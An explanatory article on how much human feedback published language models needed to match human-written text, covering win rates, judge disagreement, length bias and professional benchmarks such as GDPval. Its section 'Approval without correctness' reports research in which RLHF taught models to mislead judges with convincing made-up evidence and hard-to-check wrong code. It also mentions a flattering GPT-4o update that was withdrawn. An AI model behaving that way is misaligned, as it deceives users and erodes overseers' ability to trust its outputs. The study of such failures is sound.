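The developer could also keep some users on a fixed older version for a month while the others receive every update, similar to how Chen and colleagues released their first policy again. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of all the updates, so in the example above, 40,000 users per group would be enough to detect the full one-point change. The month also gives effects such as emotional reliance time to appear, although the developer would still have to measure them and work out which update was responsible.

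## How many feedback samples has it taken to match human-written text?

Published models have matched or beaten human-written text after as few as 100 critiques and as many as 65,000 comparisons. Most of this range comes from differences in the human text they were compared with and the models that training started from. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used GPT-3 or smaller models, so their counts are not estimates of what a developer would need today.

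### Comparisons and Reddit users' own summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit users' own summaries both for supervised fine-tuning and as the human-written text to compare their policies' summaries against. They kept only posts with summaries of 24–48 tokens, which left about 117,000 for training. They then collected 64,832 comparisons for the reward model.

Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained policy to those the posters wrote 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on the same feedback comparisons, the figure was about 70%.

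Part of that lead is due to length. The policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit because labellers liked fuller summaries. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each choice from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the feedback-trained policies' win rates by about five percentage points, so the larger one still won about 65% of the time.

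Labellers also scored each summary on its own, from 1 to 7. They gave a perfect 7 for overall quality to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size. The policy improved most on coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary included.

These results show that 65,000 comparisons were enough to beat Reddit posters. Far fewer may have been enough to match them, since the supervised model already won 43% of the time.

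Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit-trained policy came close to human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles without any feedback labels for news in its training. Its summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, while the human-written reference summaries averaged 5.54 and were nearly twice as long. But copying the first three sentences of each article scored higher than both, averaging 6.23.

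The researchers found this strange and checked by hand. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 20 of the 143 cases they examined, labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. So the number of labels needed to match human text means little unless we know how good that text was.

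### Long answers and whole books

For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI taught GPT-3 to use a text-based web browser to answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Contractors first gave roughly 6,000 demonstrations of how to research and write answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then made roughly 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, which OpenAI used to train a reward model.

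He (2021) reports in Synced that evaluators preferred the best 175-billion-parameter version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the dataset's reference answers from Reddit 69% of the time. This version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

OpenAI points out that the model beat the same kind of demonstrations it had learned from. Best-of-n sampling makes this less surprising, because the model had 64 attempts and the demonstrator submitted only one answer. If only one attempt in ten were better than the demonstrator's answer, the 64 would still include about six better ones on average, and the reward model would have to pick just one of them.

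The two win rates come from the same model and the same set of labels, but the 13-point difference between them reflects changes in the evaluation method as well as in the human answers. For the comparison with the Reddit answers, *WebGPT* removed the citations from the model's answers, hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions.

Summarising whole books was much harder. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used demonstrations and comparisons to train GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the complete book. The model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. A model can evidently write a good paragraph long before it can combine hundreds of them coherently.

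### From 100 critiques to 5,000

The smallest count is 100, from Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, an earlier version of their work on critiques. They wrote critiques of InstructGPT's summaries of 100 Reddit posts, and InstructGPT produced 20 rewrites of each summary. They used a separate model to select the rewrite closest in meaning to each critique, then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the 100 chosen rewrites.

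On 100 new posts, the fine-tuned model won 51.0% of comparisons with the posters' own summaries, counting ties as half a win, with a standard error of 5.0 points. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as "roughly human-level summarization ability" from 100 samples of feedback. They said they planned larger evaluations to confirm it.

A year later, the larger evaluation gave a much weaker result. Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators to supply a comparison, a critique and an ideal summary for each of 5,000 training posts. The annotators' summaries replaced the Reddit ones as the human standard. On 698 test posts, GPT-3's summaries beat the human ones 19.6% of the time after training on 100 critique-based rewrites and 31.3% of the time after 5,000.

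Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the 5,000 commissioned human summaries didn't produce parity either. The model won 28.9%, slightly less than with the rewrites, even though judges rated the commissioned summaries higher. The researchers suggest that the rewrites were easier to learn from. The original GPT-3 could already predict them better than the human summaries, probably because a closely related model had written them.

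Scheurer and colleagues also needed the comparisons to reach parity. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on all 5,000 comparisons, had the critique-trained GPT-3 write 64 summaries of each test post, and kept the one with the highest score. This system had a 50.8% win rate against human-written summaries.

That figure comes from a separate evaluation, in which the critique-trained model won 36.0% without best-of-64 sampling. The same summaries had won 31.3% before, so the 4.7-point increase came from the judging. Best-of-64 sampling from text-davinci-001 (the 2022 paper's InstructGPT) won 45.1% without critiques.

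The comparisons seem to have contributed more than the critiques. Dropping best-of-64 sampling lowered performance by 14.8 points, while dropping the critiques lowered it by 5.7, although the second change also replaced the model that wrote the summaries. The comparisons also took only a third as long to collect, but using them this way means the developer has to pay for 64 summaries every time a user asks for one.

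| Study | Task | Policy | Feedback | Human-written opponent | Win rate | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reddit summaries | 1.3 billion parameters | 64,832 comparisons | Posters' own summaries | 61% | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reddit summaries | 6.7 billion parameters | 64,832 comparisons | Posters' own summaries | About 70%, or 65% at equal length | No |
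| *WebGPT*, 2021 | Researched answers | GPT-3, 175 billion | About 21,500 comparisons and 6,000 demonstrations | Demonstrators' answers | 56% | Best of 64 |
| *WebGPT*, 2021 | Researched answers | GPT-3, 175 billion | Same | Reddit answers | 69% | Best of 64 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | Reddit summaries | GPT-3, 175 billion | 100 critiques | Posters' own summaries | 51.0 ± 5.0% | No |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit summaries | GPT-3, 175 billion | 100 critiques | Commissioned summaries | 19.6 ± 1.5% | No |
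| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit summaries | GPT-3, 175 billion | 5,000 critiques | Commissioned summaries | 31.3 ± 1.7%; 36.0 ± 1.8% when judged again | No |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit summaries | text-davinci-001 | 5,000 comparisons | Commissioned summaries | 45.1 ± 1.9% | Best of 64 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit summaries | GPT-3, 175 billion | 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparisons | Commissioned summaries | 50.8 ± 1.9% | Best of 64 |

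### Why 100 critiques gave 51% and then 20%

The drop occurs mainly because the comparison is against better human summaries. When people compared the two kinds of human summary directly in Scheurer and colleagues' study, they preferred the commissioned ones 72.0% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The 2022 model's 51% win rate against the Reddit summaries means odds of 51 to 49, or 1.04. The commissioned summaries beat the Reddit ones with odds of 72 to 28, or 2.57. Dividing 1.04 by 2.57 gives odds of 0.40, so the 2022 model should have won about 29% of comparisons against the commissioned summaries. The same calculation works for the other systems in both studies.

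| System | Against Reddit summaries, 2022 | Expected against commissioned summaries | Measured in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 35.0% | 17% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on 100 of its first drafts | 44.0% | 23% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3 trained on 100 critique-based rewrites | 51.0% | 29% | 19.6% |

By this estimate, the opponent accounts for about 22 of the 31 points that the critique-trained model lost. The conversion assumes that quality lies on a single scale and that the posts in both studies were equally hard. With only 100 test posts in 2022, the expected figures could easily be off by several points.

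Annotators may have preferred the commissioned summaries partly because they were longer. The commissioned summaries averaged 41.0 tokens, compared with 32.5 for the Reddit summaries and 29.3 for text-davinci-001's. Scheurer and colleagues also found that picking the longest of several rewrites beat picking one at random 65% of the time. Reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons did no better, at 62–63%. A summariser that used more of its 48-token limit might have closed some of the gap without any feedback.

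In 2022, the critique-trained GPT-3 beat InstructGPT by 16 points. In 2023, with the same number of critiques, it was three points behind InstructGPT and level with GPT-3 trained on text-davinci-001's uncorrected drafts. A stronger opponent should lower every system's score without changing their order, so something about the critiques or the judging must have changed too, unless the 2022 ranking was largely luck.

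Scheurer and colleagues list seven differences between the studies and stress one of them, who wrote the critiques. In 2022 the researchers wrote them, following instructions to say how the summary should improve. In 2023 hired annotators wrote them and could describe the most important fault however they liked. A critique like "Mention that she has already moved out" specifies what a rewriting model should add, while "misses the main point" does not.

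Choosing the rewrite closest in meaning to the critique worked well with the researchers' critiques, but was no better than picking at random with the annotators' critiques. We'd expect this if the annotators described the fault and not the correction.

In 2022, the researchers who wrote the critiques also judged the final summaries. If they cared about, say, stating the poster's question, their critiques would have trained the model to do that, and they would have rated its summaries higher for it. This could happen without conscious favouritism, because a model trained on one small group's taste will tend to look better to that group than to others. The studies also used different prompts and training settings, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

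The reverse conversion gives an expected win rate against Reddit summaries of about 54% for the model trained on 5,000 critiques and about 73% for the full system with best-of-64 sampling. The latter is close to the 70% that Stiennon and colleagues achieved with 13 times as many comparisons, but they had no critiques, and their policy was one twenty-sixth the size and wrote only one summary per post.

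### What each additional label adds

Very few researchers have measured how a model's win rate against human text changes with the number of labels. In the 2023 comparison, increasing the number of critiques from 100 to 5,000 raised the win rate by 11.7 points. That is 5.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly two points on average.

A straight line in percentage points would eventually pass 100%, so it makes more sense to assume that each doubling multiplies the odds of winning by a constant factor:

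$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = s + g\,\log_2 n$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ critiques, $g$ is the gain per doubling, and $s$ depends on the starting model and the opponent. The two measurements give a $g$ of about 0.11. If the trend continues, the model would need nearly 700,000 critiques to match the commissioned summaries. Using the 36.0% from the second evaluation instead of 31.3% lowers the estimate to about 74,000.

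Neither number is a reliable forecast, since a line through two points can't show whether the curve bends, and the two models used different learning rates. But their disagreement shows that when the curve is this flat, a five-point difference in one win rate changes the estimated number of critiques ninefold.

Reward models offer more data points because researchers can test them without training a new policy each time. Scheurer and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons and checked how often it predicted people's choices. Stiennon and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and models of several sizes.

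| Comparisons | Accuracy at each end | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 (Scheurer and colleagues) | 53.4% to 67.2% | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 to 5,000 (Scheurer and colleagues) | 67.2% to 73.4% | 2.7 points |
| 8,000 to 64,000 (Stiennon and colleagues) | Varies with model size | 1.1 points |

Even the gain per doubling shrinks quickly. Bai and colleagues also found about one point per doubling in their helpfulness data. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the two teams used different models and data. On a smaller set of 200 posts, going from 1,000 to 5,000 comparisons added only one point in total. Accuracy also can't approach 100%, because Scheurer and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another only 70% of the time.

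With 100 comparisons, the reward model was barely better than chance, so using it to pick the best of 64 summaries would have been close to picking one at random. A developer with so few samples would probably do better collecting critiques or example answers, which can improve the policy without a reward model.

Later labels may still be useful despite the flattening, because a small gain in accuracy may matter a good deal when the reward model has to choose among 64 similar summaries. Nobody has published a reliable conversion from accuracy to win rate. In a broader 2024 study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues found that larger and more varied datasets improved reward models, but that training policies with RLHF brought diminishing returns to extra compute and scaled less efficiently than pretraining. For example, generating more responses per prompt helped at first, but the gains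 soon stopped.

The curves from Asghari and colleagues (2026) also flatten, but they plot wins against the starting policy, so they can't show when a model would match human writers.

Developers can also collect several labels per pair to improve accuracy, instead of labelling more pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most pairs, to cover as many as possible. They found that, at the scale of their dataset, removing the less confident labels, or those from the labellers who agreed least with others, generally made the reward model worse.

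Scheurer and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on about 90,000 comparisons published by Stiennon and colleagues, for the same task and the same kind of Reddit post. It predicted the choices of Scheurer's annotators 68.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the version trained on their own 5,000 comparisons. On Stiennon's test set, the version trained on the 90,000 comparisons was more accurate, at 69.3% compared with 61.9%.

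So 5,000 labels from the right annotators, on the right model's summaries, were worth more than 18 times as many from elsewhere. The instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that the difference came from the annotators and the summaries they compared. A developer therefore can't count on matching someone else's results by combining public datasets until they contain the same number of labels.

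### How the starting model changes the count

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues tested how much GPT-3's summaries improved with 100 human critiques. Before fine-tuning, its summaries beat Reddit summaries in 19.0% of comparisons. Fine-tuning it on 100 of InstructGPT's first drafts, without any critiques, raised this to 44.0%, and the critique-based rewrites brought it to 51.0%. About 25 of the 32 percentage points gained therefore came from imitating InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback.

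The count of 100 excludes those earlier labels. In a direct comparison, the model trained on rewrites beat the one trained on first drafts 57% of the time, with a standard error of five points, so the critiques probably helped. But they were a small addition to work that many other annotators had already done. The 65,000 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues likewise came on top of 117,000 summaries written by Reddit users.

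A critique also helps only to the extent that the model can act on it. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability by asking models to delete up to three specified words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did this exactly right 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion version 8.2%, and the two smaller ones less than 2%. If a small model had done the rewriting, 5,000 critiques might have achieved almost nothing. A developer could avoid this problem by having a large model rewrite the text and then training a small one on the results.

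Model size also affects how many comparisons are needed, though less dramatically. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. By those figures, doubling the reward model's size improves accuracy about as much as collecting roughly three times as many labels. The team always made the policy and reward model the same size, so some of the larger policy's higher win rate against Reddit posters probably came from its larger reward model.

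Meta saw a similar result with Llama 2 before training it on any preferences. It stopped collecting example answers at 27,540, after its researchers examined 180 cases and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those written by its annotators. Meta then moved more of its annotation effort to comparisons. By this informal check, for which Meta published no win rate, the model needed almost no comparisons to match the annotators.

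Because the curve is so flat, small differences in the starting win rate greatly change the number of critiques needed to reach parity. With the slope estimated above, a model that starts at 25% needs about a sixth as many as one that starts at 20%. The choice of human-written summaries for comparison matters even more. On the same line, the model would need about 1,900 critiques to match the Reddit summaries and about 370 times as many to match the commissioned ones.

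A current model has already been trained on years of other people's feedback, so it would probably start well above GPT-3 on a 48-token summary and might need no new labels to match a Reddit poster. The old counts also don't help predict how many labels it would need on a task where it still loses badly to experts. The developer would have to measure the starting win rate against the experts' text, train on a few batches of increasing size, say 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, and see how fast the win rate rises. Even then, extrapolating far beyond the last batch would be risky.

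## Does winning against human-written text show human-level quality?

A model can tie with human-written text without reaching human-level quality. The tie could come from a small sample or easy tasks, and judges sometimes like text that is wrong.

### How precise the published ties are

For $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate $w$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

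The 2022 model that learned from 100 critiques won 51.0% of comparisons on 100 posts, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 41% to 61%, so the model's true win rate could be well below or well above half.

Scheurer and colleagues reduced the standard error to 1.9 points in 2023 by using 698 test posts. Their best system had a win rate of 50.8%, with a range of about 47% to 55%. This rules out a large difference from the human-written text, but the system could still be slightly better or worse.

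Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that two things are equal. To show that a model matches people, evaluators would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say three percentage points, and then check that the whole 95% confidence interval for its win rate lies between 47% and 53%. Even if the model matched people exactly, they would need about 2,900 posts to have an 80% chance of passing this check.

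### What an average hides

Suppose 80% of the test posts are simple and the rest are complicated. A model that wins 60% of the time on the simple posts and 10% on the complicated ones averages 50%. Adding more posts of both kinds would only make that average more precise, so evaluators have to report the results for simple and complicated posts separately.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found differences of this kind when it tested models on professional work. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's. The models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

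Win rates varied even more by file type. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, won 48% of the time on PowerPoint presentations but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause. Either way, Opus 4.1's overall result would be a poor guide for someone who wants plain text.

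A win rate also counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to grade the GPT-5 work that had lost. The experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version.

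GPT-5 lost about three-fifths of its contests, so catastrophic work made up a little under 2% of its output. The exercise covered only GPT-5's work, so we can't tell whether professionals make such mistakes less often.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

Scheurer and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 70% of the time, and with the researchers 81% of the time on selected examples. To see how this affects a win rate, suppose one summary in each pair is better and each judge picks it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 70% then means each judge is right about 82% of the time.

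If the model's summary is the better one for a share $q$ of the posts, its expected win rate is

$$w = \tfrac12 + \left(q - \tfrac12\right)\sqrt{2A-1}$$

With $A$ at 70%, the square root is 0.63. A model that writes the better summary for 30% of the posts would have a win rate of 37%, and one that does so for 70% would have 63%. If the judges were only guessing, every model would have a win rate of 50%. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards that figure, so a model that is worse than people looks closer to them than it is, and so does one that is better. By this formula, the 31.3% that Scheurer and colleagues measured after training on 5,000 critiques would mean that the model wrote the better summary only about 20% of the time.

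Real judges don't behave quite like this. They disagree more when two texts are close in quality, and some of their disagreement comes from differences in taste. If half of readers want short summaries and half want full ones, neither kind is better, and a win rate of 50% could mean that the model satisfies the same half of its readers every time.

Agreement rates also have sampling error. Stiennon and colleagues report 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, with a standard error of two points, and 73% among researchers, with a standard error of four points. The difference could easily be chance, so we can't conclude that the labellers had become better judges than the researchers.

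### Preferences that judges share

Judges can agree because they share a preference that has little to do with quality, and collecting more judgements won't remove its effect. A preference for longer text is a well-documented example. Adjusting for length lowered the 70% win rate of Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy by about five percentage points. Differences in length also explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

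The policy's real advantage may lie somewhere between the unadjusted and adjusted figures. Stiennon and colleagues point out that choosing the right length is part of the task, since a longer summary can include more of the post. Their adjustment removes the credit for useful detail along with any credit for length alone.

Judges may also prefer a text that still has its main fault. Scheurer and colleagues had crowdworkers check whether each new summary fixed the most important problem raised in the critique of the first draft.

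| Summary | Fixed the main problem | Win rate against the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rewrite without the critique | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Model's rewrite with the critique, best of five | 57.4% | 69.1% |

Rewrites without a critique usually did not fix the main problem, but judges still preferred them to the drafts. Summaries that people wrote from scratch avoided the problem 74.0% of the time. Asking judges about one specific fault can therefore reveal a gap in quality that their overall preferences partly hide.

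### Approval without correctness

Training on human approval could teach a model to make its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

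They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on votes by Chatbot Arena users and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments for the same kind of question. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Human judges in a pilot study had relied on similar checks, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

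The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The judges saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
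|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column includes only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. After training, the judges in the second row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two answers.

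Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. The original model also made up evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model's arguments often contradicted themselves. After training, the made-up evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the original's error was easy to spot.

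The judges hadn't become careless. They used all three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of the judges made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When the researchers kept the training method the same but rewarded the correct answer itself, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled judges far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

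Wen and colleagues also tried using a detector, which reads a model's internal activations, to catch the problem that people missed. It was not much better than guessing on their model, although it had identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

Judges had only three minutes for the questions, and a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The programming reward was also unusually easy to satisfy with a wrong program. These results are a stronger warning about long or technical outputs than about short summaries, which a judge can check against the post in a minute or so. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated accuracy separately and scored the feedback-trained policies higher than the supervised ones, which is some reassurance.

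More careful labels may not be enough, though. The people whose judgements trained the second reward model had no time limit, yet judges still accepted many more wrong answers afterwards. In a later case from a released product, users in an A/B test liked a GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew it in 2025.

### Comparisons with professionals

GDPval avoids some of these weaknesses. Patwardhan and colleagues built it from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. A task might need spreadsheets, slides or a legal document, and typically takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

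In the 2025 results, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the professional's or better. This figure counts ties as full wins, so a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If experts called a tenth of the comparisons ties, for example, it would score 55%.

The figure's precision is also hard to judge. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three experts graded each deliverable, which makes 1,980 comparisons. If they were all independent, the 95% range would be 45% to 50%. But the nine comparisons for each task involve the same assignment. In the worst case, they would give no more information than one comparison, and the range would be 41% to 54%.

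Despite their training and the extra hour, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as Scheurer and colleagues' annotators did. They could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself. Appearance also mattered, and Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude's lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean its work was more accurate.

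The 2026 scores are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if a third of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win would give it about 68%, well above parity at 50%. But OpenAI reported these figures on its own test, and it published the 220 tasks in 2025, so developers have had time to tune their models for them.

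The test also leaves out much of what professionals do. Its tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation with a client or colleague. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A high win rate also saves less time if someone has to check all the work. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, but its win rate was 39%. If a person reviewed every attempt and redid the ones that lost, the job would get done only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. On the same assumptions, a win rate of 85% would make it about 2.3 times as fast. Assuming that every losing attempt must be redone is too pessimistic, since many were usable,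 but the calculation also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

Newer results are harder to compare with human work. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the company used GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 points over the previous Astra, which doesn't show how either model compares with professionals.

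Other tests of professional work give very different results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on tasks from banking, law and consulting that take several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November. GDPx covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where its developers expect advanced models to be most valuable. Their *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. These percentages aren't on the same scale as GDPval's, but they show how much "professional level" depends on the tasks a tester picks.

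Wins are harder to interpret when language models do the judging. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, describes a version of GDPval run by the company Artificial Analysis, in which three language models are the judges and about 1000 Elo points represents the level of human experts. A score above that level doesn't establish that human experts would prefer the model's work. In OpenAI's own trial, an automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

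### Why the gains don't come with a label count

The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% can't be converted into a number of feedback samples, because some improvements need no new training. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points by prompting it to check its files for formatting errors. Letting the models reason for longer also helped.

Differences between generations of models also have many causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Better pretraining can improve a model's writing before anyone has compared two of its answers.

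Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a human judge. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a calculation gives the right number. Wen and colleagues' control run used this kind of check and made the model more accurate, which training on human approval had not done. It's unclear how to count such feedback, because a person may write a test once and a computer can then use it to score a million programs.

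To measure what preference labels contribute, a developer would have to train several copies of one model on different numbers of labels, keep everything else the same, and have professionals judge the results. GDPval uses 220 tasks and nine comparisons per task, each taking at least an hour, so judging one copy would take about 2,000 hours of experts' time and judging five would take about 10,000. Even then, a difference of two or three points between copies could be due to chance because there are so few tasks.
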